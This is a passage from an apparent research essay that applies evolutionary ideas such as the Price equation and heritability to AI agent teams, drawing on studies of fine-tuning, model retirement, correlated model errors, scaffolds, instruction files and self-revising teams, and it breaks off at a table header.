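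Many developers do publish their fine-tunes, mostly on the website Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used the records of 1.86 million models there to draw family trees, including that of an IBM model with 146 recorded descendants over five generations. It also compared the models' labels, such as licence, language and task. Models from the same family had more similar labels than random pairs, which is Godfrey-Smith's test for inheritance. Yet two fine-tunes of one parent were, on average, more like each other than like the parent. This can happen when developers keep making the same changes. For example, if a parent's labels list many languages and most of its fine-tunes list only English, those fine-tunes will match each other but not the parent. Models with identical labels can still behave differently, so the study is better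 evidence about developers' habits than about models' behaviour. Still, those habits suggest that separately fine-tuned models may be more alike than their number would imply.

### How common fine-tunes are

Most agent teams seem to use models without fine-tuning them. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed the developers of 20 agent systems between April and November 2025. Fourteen used models as the vendor supplied them. Five used supervised fine-tuning, three of them only for certain large clients, and one used models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results instead of supplying example answers. Seventeen of the 20 relied on closed models, which customers can use but not download, and ten named Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT models.

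The developers said that fine-tuning takes a lot of work and that they would have to repeat it whenever the base model changed. Some did it anyway, including the developers of three of the four systems with a strict limit on response time. The researchers found their interviewees partly through professional contacts and caution against treating the figures as estimates for the whole industry.

A larger survey, LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, gives a somewhat higher figure. It drew 1,340 responses in November and December 2025, and 57% of organisations were not fine-tuning. LangChain sells tools for building agents, and about half of the respondents worked at companies with fewer than 100 people. The remaining 43% is probably an upper limit on the share of teams that run on fine-tunes, because an organisation that fine-tunes one model may use others for most of its work. For example,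 Thomson Reuters now has its own legal model, but Lorica reports that it handles only 5 to 10% of model use in the company's legal assistant, CoCounsel, and that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, along with some smaller ones, handle the rest.

### OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning

OpenAI began to wind down self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026, when it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2 it also stopped accepting jobs from those that had not used a fine-tune in the previous 60 days. According to OpenAI, the remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tunes will run only until OpenAI retires their base models.

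That will not be long. OpenAI's *Model optimization* lists the only models open to fine-tuning as three versions of GPT-4.1, one version of GPT-4o and o4-mini, all of which date from April 2025 or earlier. OpenAI scheduled the last of these for shutdown on January 14, 2027, so a model trained just before the deadline for new jobs will run for little more than a week. (Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after that.)

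| Base model | OpenAI's shutdown date for fine-tunes | Microsoft's shutdown date for fine-tunes | Replacement OpenAI recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | January 14, 2027 | October 14, 2027 | GPT-6 Luna |
| GPT-4.1 mini | January 14, 2027 | October 14, 2027 | GPT-6 Luna |
| GPT-4o | January 14, 2027 | October 1, 2027 | GPT-6 Luna |
| GPT-4.1 nano | October 23, 2026 | October 14, 2027 | GPT-5.4 nano |
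| o4-mini | October 23, 2026 | October 16, 2027 | GPT-5.6 Terra |

The October 2026 dates and the replacements come from the August version of OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Microsoft sells access to the same models, and in a mid-2026 schedule it gave fine-tunes about a year longer than the base models. So how long a fine-tune lasts depends on the host's policy as well as the base model. Few companies seem to be affected, though, since Microsoft counted its customers for fine-tuned GPT-4o models in the hundreds.

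In an email that Tessl quotes, OpenAI told developers that newer base models follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, which makes much fine-tuning unnecessary. If so, many customers will lose little quality when they switch. But all the customers that replace their own fine-tunes with GPT-6 Luna will then have the same weights.

### Fine-tuning open-weight models

While OpenAI was closing its platform, other companies were training their own versions of open-weight models. In Lorica's examples, Thomson Reuters started from Alibaba's Qwen, the coding company Cursor from Kimi K2.5, and Cisco from Llama 3.1 8B. These projects go further than ordinary fine-tuning because the companies continue the model's general training on large amounts of text from their own field before training it on specific tasks. Thomson Reuters used 200 billion tokens (short pieces of text) for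 the first stage.

The software company C3 AI had a practical reason to fine-tune a model because its products use a proprietary system that public training data doesn't cover. When C3 gave models only documents to consult, they passed 11% of its internal coding tests. Leading models with agents and tools reached about 60%, but took around two minutes per response. A difference in speed or accuracy on a company's own work could easily affect which teams it keeps, and no other company can get the same result by choosing a better model from a vendor's list.

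This kind of variation can be expensive. Thomson Reuters spent less than $450,000 on computing for its final training run, but its chief technology officer put the cost of the whole two-year project at about $40 million. The company employed roughly 30 scientists and engineers and had decades of legal material to train on. C3 needed only a small group, and a simple adapter costs far less than either project.

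Public counts suggest that many people are adapting open models. According to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*, Hugging Face listed 151,448 models derived from Qwen in August 2026, about half of the 300,000 that Alibaba claimed. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's finding that people added 180 to 210 more each day in the first seven months of the year, or about 40,000 in total. These counts include copies compressed to run on cheaper hardware, as well as experiments that may never have run in a team.

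Many fine-tunes also start from the same few model families. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* shows that in 2025 a growing share of fine-tunes came from five families, led by Qwen, even though many more organisations released open models. It counted only derived models with more than five downloads, to leave out trivial ones.

Counting the teams that use open-weight models can overestimate how many have distinctive weights, because a company that runs Qwen unchanged has the same weights as everyone else who runs that model unchanged. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that in August 2026, open-weight models processed 56% of the tokens that passed through a gateway run by the hosting company Vercel. In a survey for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 79% of developers used open models, but 18% named fine-tuning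 or customising them as a difficulty. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) found them still "far from the norm" in large companies. None of these figures measures how many teams fine-tune their models.

### What happens when a base model is retired

Microsoft says that all requests to a retired model fail. Some customers avoid this because Microsoft moves them to another model first. According to Private DevOps, Microsoft automatically upgraded standard GPT-4o deployments, region by region, when it retired the model in October 2026. Those customers' agent teams received a different base model even though the customers hadn't decided to change anything.

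In the Price equation, a change of model belongs to the inheritance term, because it makes teams differ from their predecessors without anyone keeping or copying some teams in preference to others. Its effect on between-team variance depends on how the new model interacts with the rest of the configuration. If the model raises every team's score for some trait by the same amount, the average rises and the variance stays the same. But if half the teams have an instruction to write tests and the new model writes tests without being told, all the teams will write tests, and the difference that their customers created in the prompt will no longer affect their behaviour.

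An upgrade can also make teams differ more. Pan and colleagues found that prompts and scaffolds often become fitted to one model's behavior, so a newer and more capable model may break a team's workflow. One of the 20 developers had to keep old models running alongside the new ones. If an upgrade breaks some configurations but not others, companies will have a new reason to keep some teams and retire the rest, though the vendor will decide when that happens.

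Changing the base model usually disrupts a fine-tuned lineage more, because its weights cannot move to the new base. The training data can still be reused. Lorica reports that C3 has repeated its training process on five generations of open models, and Microsoft invited OpenAI's customers to bring their data and fine-tune on its platform instead. The new model then inherits from the old one through the training examples, and its resemblance to the old one depends on how the new base responds to them. Team heritability across such a change is therefore likely to be well below the near-perfect value for copied weights, though none of these companies has published a measurement of it.

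Companies that use open-weight models can avoid forced model retirements by running the old weights on their own machines. C3 changed base models anyway, because better ones had appeared.

OpenAI's shutdown schedule gives an idea of how long a lineage can last. It released this version of GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and will shut it down after 21 months. GPT-5.4 nano, the replacement it recommended for fine-tunes of GPT-4.1 nano, will last just over 12 months, until April 1, 2027. A company that reviewed its teams every quarter and copied the best would get about four to seven rounds of selection on a fine-tune before its base model was shut down, and fewer if it trained the fine-tune late in the model's life.

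### How much base models differ in behaviour

Without fine-tunes, teams can still differ in their weights if their companies choose different base models. How much this matters depends on how differently the models behave. Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong.

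On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models from a group of 71 both answered wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice would have given 33%. On another set of 12,032 questions, most with ten options, pairs from a group of 349 models agreed on 42% of the questions they both got wrong, against 13% by chance. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would probably agree more often than chance. But in the larger group, sharing a company raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures, so newer models may be more alike than the ones in the study.

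The researchers also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75 to the power of 20). When each firm picked a language model at random to rank them, about 20% got no interviews. Some of the agreement between the models is no doubt justified, since a weak applicant should do badly everywhere, but 20 separate choices of model still produced much less variety than 20 independent judges would have.

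In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found similar results with forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus, and the correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The models may have seen some outcomes in training, so Spiro repeated the analysis without the 154 questions that all three had answered correctly and with extreme confidence. The average correlation went from 0.77 to 0.78.

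These correlations probably overstate how alike the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes and 0 for no), so any two forecasters' errors on a question include the same outcome. Suppose two people who know nothing guess independently around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the answer to half the questions is yes. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25, and each person's errors have a variance of 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29, so their errors have a correlation of 0.25 / 0.29, or about 0.86. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but those figures are comparable only if they were calculated the same way on the same kind of question.

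A coordination game avoids this problem because it has no correct answers. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models and a group of people to name things such as a city or a letter of the alphabet. Some players earned a reward for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, some for giving a different answer, and some for any valid answer. Among players rewarded for matching, two copies of one model matched 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two people. Among those rewarded for differing, copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people. Two players choosing at random from four options would match 25% of the time, so these copies behaved roughly as if they had only four answers to choose from.

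Pairs of different models matched less often in every version of the game, so the choice of base model makes some difference. But these pairs were still better than people at matching and worse at differing. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, helped them differ but did not close the gap with people. If companies ask their AI teams for something distinctive, such as a product name or an unusual research idea, many may get the same answer even when they use different vendors.

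Selection between teams depends on more than whether their models agree on errors and city names. Kim and colleagues set aside differences in accuracy, but a team's overall accuracy probably matters more than its particular mistakes when a company decides whether to keep it. Models also differ in cost and speed. So base models supply variation that can affect a team's fitness, and this variation is heritable when a copy of the team keeps the same model. But it may not last. The engineers Pan and colleagues interviewed tested the most powerful models they could get and chose the one that did best on their own task. If many companies test the same few models on similar tasks, they will tend to choose the same one.

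### Mixing models inside a team

Many companies use more than one model. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 59% of agent systems used several, although only 22 respondents answered that question. In LangChain's survey, more than three quarters of organisations did. A common reason is cost, since a developer can send simple tasks to a small model and hard ones to a large model.

Mixing models within a team raises within-team variance, but its effect on between-team variance depends on who else uses the same mix. Take teams of five agents and two models, A and B. If half the companies run only A and half run only B, the between-team variance in the share of agents running A is 0.25. If half the companies instead run four agents on A and one on B, and the rest do the reverse, the between-team variance falls to 0.09 and the within-team variance rises from zero to 0.16. If every company runs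 four on A and one on B, the within-team variance is still 0.16 but the between-team variance is zero. Vendors can unintentionally make teams alike in this way. Microsoft offers a model router, which picks a model for each request, and companies that leave the choice to it all use the same rule for mixing.

In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) found that agents behaved more alike in groups of copies of one model than in groups of different models. Over 208 runs, groups discussed a project, usually plans for a food-delivery app, with no assigned roles. Two other models coded each of 13,786 messages for behaviours such as taking the lead or agreeing. El Kandoussi then compared the agents' profiles within each group using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two agents show the behaviours in the same proportions. The average was 0.85 in groups of copies of one model and 0.56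 in groups of seven different models.

All 21 groups in the main mixed condition had the same seven models. The models varied within each group, but the groups were configured identically, as they would be if every company used the same mix. The study also did not measure the quality of the groups' plans, so it cannot show whether companies would have a reason to prefer mixed teams.

El Kandoussi's experiment included an eighth model that its host had already retired, so every call to it returned an error notice to the group. In 6 of the 21 mixed runs, other agents responded to its absence, sometimes by taking over or reassigning its tasks. A mixed team may therefore keep working when one of its base models is retired, whereas a team that runs entirely on that model will stop.

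Different weights alone did not make the agents behave differently. The mixed groups had a two-line prompt that gave each agent a name and listed the others. When El Kandoussi removed this prompt, the average similarity in mixed groups rose from 0.56 to 0.89, slightly higher than among copies of a single model that had the prompt.

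## Do scaffolds and orchestrators make teams differ?

El Kandoussi's two-line prompt was part of the scaffold, the software around the model. Companies can change a scaffold far more easily than a model's weights, and anyone who has the scaffold's files can copy it exactly. How much variation scaffolds create depends on how strongly they affect what agents do and whether companies use different ones.

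### One task under two scaffolds

Suppose a company wants an agent to fix a fault in a program whose tests take two minutes to run. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) compares scaffolds that would handle this job differently. Mini-swe-agent gives the model a single tool, a command line, and stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. The model has to start the tests in the background and check the result later, or run only some of them. OpenCode has separate tools for reading, searching and editing files and no time limit on commands, so the same model can run all the tests in one step.

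A scaffold's rule for ending a session also affects results. If the session ends as soon as the model stops calling tools, a model that stops before saving its fix fails the task. A scaffold can instead check for a finished result before closing the session. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) found that a submission check in the scaffold ZeroClaw raised one model's score on questions about long patient histories from 0.42 to 0.51.

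If the company uses a team, the orchestrator also determines which agents receive which messages. The programmer could get the fault report directly, or a planner could read it and pass on instructions, which takes extra work. *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (Hwang, Choi and Lee, 2026) tested a team in which a planner passed web research to an agent with a stronger model. The team made 46.8 model calls per question and answered 48.3% correctly, while the stronger model alone made 22.6 calls and answered 51.7% correctly.

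A scaffold's code can make decisions that another scaffold would leave to the model, such as whether to retry after a failure. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme case in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. The task was to collect trade records from a service that returned them a page at a time, sometimes failed, and mixed in duplicates and rows of totals. In the original scaffold, fixed code retried failed requests, turned the pages, cleaned the data and submitted it, while the model only filled in a template. Seven models submitted identical data. On the published leaderboard, Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The researchers then left these decisions to the model and compared its submission with the correct records. Scores now ranged from 0 for two older open-weight models to 0.974 out of 1 for Claude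 Fable 5.

So a scaffold can erase differences between base models as well as create its own. If two companies run different models inside the original scaffold, their teams have different weights but identical results, and only cost or speed could be a reason to keep one team over the other.

### From a 34-point gap to 0.3% of the variance

Measurements of how much scaffolds matter seem to contradict each other. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks the scaffold, or harness, often matters more than the choice among leading models. They cite results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, on 50 programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks with a scaffold called SWE-Agent and 34% with another, HAL Generalist. GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%, respectively, also a gap of 34 points,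 and the gap for o4-mini was nearly 48 points.

Dan and colleagues found that the scaffold had almost no effect on whether a run succeeded. They ran three open-weight models (GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling) under three scaffolds (mini-swe-agent, OpenCode and Pi) on 642 programming tasks. Differences in task difficulty explained 31.7% of the variance in success. The model explained 2.65%, the scaffold 0.29%, and the pairing of model and scaffold 0.36%. The remaining 65% was unexplained variation between runs.

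The results in *MedicalHarness* fall in between. Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models under five scaffolds (Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw, Hermes and ZeroClaw) on 107 medical tasks, three times each. The tasks included calculating risk scores, searching patient histories, screening patients for clinical trials and resolving insurance denials in a browser. For each kind of task, the researchers split the average score of a model in a scaffold on one run into five parts:

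y = μ + α + β + γ + ε

- μ is the average over all models, scaffolds and runs.
- α is the model's effect: how far its average over all scaffolds lies from μ.
- β is the scaffold's effect: how far its average over all models lies from μ.
- γ is the interaction: how much better or worse this pairing does than α and β would predict.
- ε is how far this run differs from the average for the same pairing.

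Every model ran in every scaffold equally often, so the squared effects add up exactly to the total variation, as between-team and within-team variance do. Averaged over the four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the scaffold for 12%, the interaction between the two for 12% and differences between runs for 18%.

The interaction was large because some models gained far more than others from the same change of scaffold. On the questions about patient histories, switching from ZeroClaw to Claude Code raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.36 to 0.80, but Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's only from 0.67 to 0.86. No scaffold was best for every model, and the best scaffold clearly beat the runner-up in only 2 of 20 combinations of model and task type.

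### Why the measurements disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as variation. Dan and colleagues analyzed the variance in single-run outcomes, which differ mostly because of the task or for reasons nobody measured. Wang and colleagues analyzed the variance in averages over many tasks, where these differences mostly cancel out. We can compare the studies by looking only at the variance explained by the model, the scaffold and their interaction. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, these three together explain 3.3% of the total variance. The scaffold explains 0.29% of the total, or about 9% of the explained part.

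Zhang, Xu and colleagues also ran their own experiment, with three models and three scaffolds on 100 programming tasks. The simplest scaffold had no retries, no checks and no way to shorten a long history. The fullest had all three and could also return to an earlier state when something went wrong. The last row of the table shows the same split for the variation among the nine average scores.

| Study | What varied | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
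|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan and colleagues | Three models of unequal strength; three fully working scaffolds | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Wang and colleagues | Five models of unequal strength; five ready-made scaffolds | 71% | 15% | 15% |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | Three closely matched models; scaffolds from bare to full | 3% | 88% | 9% |

On this basis, 0.3% and 12% are not far apart. The third study differs because it compared models with similar leaderboard positions, so the choice of model could explain little of the variance, and because one of its scaffolds lacked features that most working products have. A share of variance depends on the models and scaffolds studied and would be different for another set.

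Large gaps can occur even where the average effect is small. The 44-point gap for GPT-OSS-120B comes from the same study in which scaffolds explain 12% of the variation. Looking only at the largest gap on each leaderboard therefore exaggerates the effect of a typical scaffold change.

The age of the models may explain some of the difference, but probably because newer models find the tests easy. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 date from 2025. In the study by Dan and colleagues, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved more than 95% of the tasks under every scaffold, so no scaffold could improve their results much. Inkling, the weakest of the three models, varied the most, from 84.1% to 91.6%. Strong models can still depend on their scaffolds when tasks are harder. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds and five models on questions for general assistants. Starace predicted in advance that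 more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, had the largest gap between scaffolds, at 28 points, while GPT-5.5 had a gap of only 6. The Opus gap excludes runs affected by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those runs are counted as failures. One scaffold also had different web tools from the other two, so the gaps may partly reflect the tools rather than how each scaffold organised the work.

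Scaffold quality matters more clearly. Wang and colleagues built a small scaffold and removed one part at a time. When they removed the part that summarises old history, Qwen's history exceeded its limit in 67 of 72 browser tasks, and its score fell from 0.44 to 0.05. When they hid the tools behind a search function, Qwen found the right tool but called it in a way the scaffold rejected. This happened in 95 of 96 runs on the clinical calculations, and the model used three times as many tokens for the same score. Faults this severe are easy to notice, so companies will probably fix or drop the worst scaffolds quickly. The remaining scaffolds will then differ less in how often they succeed, which leaves less variation for further selection to act on.

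Teams that use different scaffolds may still differ in cost, even when their success rates are similar. Kimi K3 solved 96.0% of tasks under Pi and 97.5% under mini-swe-agent, but it used 1.3 million tokens per solved task under Pi and 2.6 million under mini-swe-agent. A company that pays by the token could have good reason to keep the Pi team. The saving also depends on the model, since GLM-5.3 used about the same number of tokens per solved task under all three scaffolds.

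A change of scaffold can also change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score, according to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), which analysed results from 22 benchmarks. Its pooled analysis gave an 84% probability that scaffolds affect success on particular tasks more than models do. The 0.3% in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* does not include such effects. Each pairing attempted each task only once, so a scaffold's strengths on particular tasks are part of the unexplained 65%, together with luck. If scaffolds do have such strengths, a company that mostly repairs old code and one that mostly writes new code could each keep a scaffold that the other would drop, which would preserve variation across the market.

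### Ready-made and custom-built agents

A scaffold can have a large effect on performance and still create no variation between teams if every company uses the same one. Suppose companies choose between two scaffolds that differ by d in average success, and a fraction p of them use the better one. The choice then contributes p(1 − p)d² to the between-team variance. With the 34-point gap and an even split, scaffold choice produces a standard deviation of 17 points in success between teams. If 95% of companies use the better scaffold, the standard deviation is about 7 points.

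Companies that use ready-made agents such as Claude Code or Codex share most of their scaffold with the vendor's other customers, including text that customers may never see. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) examines the instructions and tool definitions that coding agents add to a project's own text, and compares them across products and releases. When a vendor changes this material, every team on the new release changes too.

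One product may account for much of the use of scaffolds. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) looked at popular projects on GitHub in October 2026. Among those with written instructions for agents and at least one recent change signed by an AI tool, 88% had a change signed by Claude. Some tools leave no signature, so this figure exaggerates Claude's share, but it suggests that many of these projects use the same scaffold.

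A company that builds its own agent writes the loop, tools and orchestrator, and calls a vendor's model from them. Its scaffold can then differ from everyone else's, and vendors cannot change it. The code can be copied exactly, but its advantage may not carry over to a different model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a scaffold that LangChain tuned for one model and that scored lower with another.

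### Changing who leads a team

Most of these studies compare fixed scaffolds. Hwang and colleagues let teams revise their own configurations and tested whether the rules for working together affected how the teams changed. Their system, AGORA (October 2026), varies two factors independently.

One is the composition of the team. The researchers used a weaker and a stronger model from the Qwen family. Some teams used only the weaker model and some used only the stronger one. In mixed teams, only the agent with the most critical job used the stronger model, which for web research was the agent that searched the web.

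The other is how the agents depend on one another and make decisions. Every team has a chair, which receives the task, calls on the other agents and submits the answer.

| Structure | Notes on teammates | Proposals for changing the team | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Any agent can make them, and all go through | Fixed |
| Collaboration | Shared freely and reviewed by teammates | Any agent can make them; reviews for and against decide | Fixed |
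| Conformity | Shared only when an agent is stuck; no review | The chair proposes and decides alone | Fixed |
| Competition | Shared as little as possible, with scores on display | The chair proposes and decides after hearing reviews | Passes to the agent with the single highest score |

After each batch of training tasks, the system updated the individual agents by one of three methods. In SkillOpt, for example, a model studied each agent's past work and drafted a new skill document, which the agent kept only if it clearly improved results. The agents then wrote notes about their teammates, except in teams with no structure, and the team could change its roles, prompts and rules. The system undid a team's changes only if the revised team did clearly worse on 20 validation problems. The researchers tried every combination on web research, questions about large bodies of code, and calculations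 from documents.

Without a structure for working together, self-revision seldom helped much. The largest gain over a strong agent that had evolved alone was 25 points, in web research with SkillOpt, where the strong agent reached 49.2% and a mixed team under competition reached 74.2%. The same team reached 62.5% under collaboration, 51.7% with no structure and 50.8% under conformity.

Competition worked here because it replaced the weak planner initially in charge with the strong search agent, which then did most of the work itself. On average, only 1.38 agents took part in each question. The search agent had also gained something from working in the team, since two of its four proposed skill documents passed the test, compared with none of four for the agent that evolved alone. In calculations from documents, the same competitive rule promoted an agent with the weaker model, and the mixed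 team scored 15.1%, compared with 21.5% when it had no structure.

Two companies could therefore start with the same agents, choose different rules for decisions, and end up with very different teams. The new chair, prompts and skill documents are part of the configuration, so a copy of the team would have them too. The size of the gains is less certain. The researchers stopped each session after 15 minutes, and several sessions shared the same hardware, which may have put teams with many active agents at a disadvantage. The 25-point gain is also the best result from many combinations.

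### Separating luck from heritable differences

When Hwang and colleagues reran an unchanged team on its validation problems, about a third of the outcomes changed. This randomness makes teams' scores differ, but successor teams don't inherit it.

If a team solves a problem with probability q, two attempts disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), and the variance of one attempt is q(1 − q). If a third of outcomes change between attempts, the average variance of an attempt is half of that, or 1/6. A score over n problems then has a variance of 1/(6n) from luck. With 20 problems, the standard deviation is about 9 percentage points, and two runs of the same team typically differ by about 13 points.

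Let V be the variance in teams' true success rates. If successors are exact copies and everyone faces the same problems, the team heritability of measured success is

heritability = V / (V + 1/(6n))

Suppose true success rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, so that V is 0.0025. If companies judge teams on 20 problems, heritability is about 0.23, and a copy of a team that scored 10 points above average should score only about 2.3 points above average. With 200 problems, heritability is 0.75 and the copy's expected advantage is 7.5 points. The teams are the same in both cases, but the longer trial lets companies better identify those whose success will carry over. A company that tries a few configurations for a week and keeps the best one may be selecting mostly for luck.

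Luck in answering the questions cannot explain AGORA's 25-point gain. Each final score came from 120 attempts, so this kind of luck would give the difference between two such scores a standard deviation of about 5 points. But chance could also have affected how the team developed. An agent might become chair, or a skill document might be accepted, because of a lucky score in an early round. The configuration would keep that change, and a copy of the team would inherit it. Hwang and colleagues let each combination evolve only once, so it isn't clear how much of the gain would recur if another team evolved under the same rules. For selection between teams, it doesn't matter whether a difference began by chance, as long as successors inherit it.

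### What projects write for their agents

Even companies that use the same ready-made agent can give it different instructions. Coding agents look for these in a file in the project's main folder, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Zarzycki checked 22,854 recently active GitHub projects in 13 programming languages, all with at least 1,000 stars (a measure of popularity). Most had neither file, but 26.3% had at least one, as did 59.6% of the 89 most popular projects.

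The files that existed were rarely copies of one another. Only 1.0% of the instruction sets were near-duplicates of another owner's set, and 3.4% shared a paragraph word for word with the sets of at least two other owners. The median set had 818 words. Some text had a common origin, since 15.8% of the sets showed signs of an automatic generator, most often the one in Claude Code, and a programming tool had inserted its own block of text in 1.6%. But owners had edited 81.8% of the sets after creating them, so sets that started from the same text did not necessarily stay alike.

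Different wording can express the same rule, so the low rate of duplication does not by itself show that the instructions differed in substance. Zarzycki used language models to sort the statements by subject. Nearly all the sets contained rules, and most covered code conventions and how to build the program, but specific requirements were less common. About half had a rule on checking work before declaring it finished, and 48.2% had a rule on writing tests. The variance of a trait that is either present or absent is greatest when half the population has it. If each set guided one team, the presence of a test-writing rule would have a between-team variance of almost 0.25, the maximum. This figure is approximate, because the models and Zarzycki often disagreed about a statement's subject, and two rules on testing may require different things.

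Among projects with rules for the messages that accompany code changes, 7.5% forbade agents to credit AI and a smaller number required them to.

A vendor can affect whether these differences reach the agents. Claude Code added support for AGENTS.md on September 18, 2026. About a month later, 2,566 of the projects had only that file. One update to a shared scaffold could therefore make teams differ more, because agents that had worked from the same defaults now received each project's own rules.

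### Does different text change behaviour?

Agents follow many of these instructions. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, told Claude Code to begin every new or modified function with a particular comment. The comment appeared in none of the 524 functions from 50 sessions without the instruction, and in 67.7% of functions from a matching set of sessions with it. Over 1,650 sessions, McMillan also varied the length of the file from 25 to 500 lines, the position of the instruction, the number of files and the presence of a contradictory rule. None had a detectable effect. Two companies' teams may therefore behave alike if their files contain the same rule, even in different layouts.

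A successor team that copies its parent's instructions exactly could also behave differently because its work is different. Compliance with instructions ranged from 45% to 84% across McMillan's five tasks, and it tended to fall as an agent wrote more functions in a session.

Some changes to an agent's prompt make little visible difference to its behavior. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), Claude Code agents spent 30 hours in a simulated island world. Five of them ran without the usual persona file and with a much shorter system prompt, and showed no clear change in the range of activities they took up. Five agents are too few to rule out a modest effect, but the result suggests that a company can rewrite its agents' described personality without changing much of what they do.

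It is less clear that instruction files help agents succeed. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) found that agents followed the files and so did more testing and exploration, but did not solve significantly more tasks. Zarzycki cites an experiment in which random rules helped as much as carefully chosen ones. If that result holds more widely, a team's success may depend on whether it has rules, but not on which rules its company chose. Instructions can also do harm. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents may follow an outdated file over the code.

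The evidence on cost is also mixed. McMillan reports that Gloaguen and colleagues found that context files raised the cost of running the models by more than 20%. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) cites a study of Codex agents that found savings in time and tokens.

An instruction to write tests is easy to copy, varies between projects and changes what agents do, but its effect on a team's fitness is uncertain. Dan and colleagues found that runs in which the agent tested its code after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of success, even after controlling for the scaffold, programming language and run length. That seems to conflict with the finding that instruction files led to more testing without significantly more success. But agents may be more likely to run a final test when they already have a working fix. If so, telling every agent to test would improve success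 less than the first result suggests. A company that judges teams by the number of tasks they solve might then have little reason to copy the instruction, and a company trying to reduce its spending might even remove it.

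## What do isolation and shared memory do to differences between teams?

The differences described so far began with a company's decision to write an instruction, order a fine-tune or pick a scaffold. Teams can also diverge without such a decision. Two companies may install the same files, but a few months later their teams may have different habits because they have done different work and written different notes about it. Whether those habits last and stay different depends on where the agents keep their notes and who else can read them.

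### Do identical teams drift apart?

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) set up societies of 12 agents, with every agent in a society running on the same model. In each round, half the agents could give away some of their resources, and the recipient got twice the amount given. Everyone grows richer if everyone gives, but each agent does better by keeping what it has. No two agents met twice, so giving benefited an agent only if other agents learned of it and rewarded it. Each agent wrote its strategy in one sentence. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each society lasted ten generations, and the researchers ran five societies for each of three models.

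Claude 3.5 Sonnet societies ended up richest on average, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. But societies running the same model also differed. Cooperation developed in three of the five Claude societies and failed in the other two. First-generation agents gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources in the three that succeeded, and 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society that starts below some threshold of generosity becomes mutually selfish. Five societies are too few to establish this, since there is a one in ten chance that the three most generous at the start would be the three that succeeded even if the two were unrelated. Such a threshold would explain, though, how an early gap of a few percentage points grew into the difference between a cooperative society and a selfish one.

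The model may also have pushed every society running on it in the same direction. In the best Claude run, newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and in the best GPT-4o run they were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes did not test this effect separately. Such a bias belongs in the inheritance term of the Price equation and would tend to make societies on the same model alike.

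Accidents matter less in large groups. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) simulated agents that had to agree on one of two words. At each step, two agents picked a word at the same time, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. To simulate thousands of agents with less computation, the researchers measured how likely a model was to pick each word after every possible history, then drew the agents' choices from those probabilities. The table gives their results for GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African". Once a group has agreed, all its agents use the same word, so the between-group variance is the share of groups that chose "African" times the share that didn't.

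| Agents in the group | Share of groups that settled on "African" | Between-group variance |
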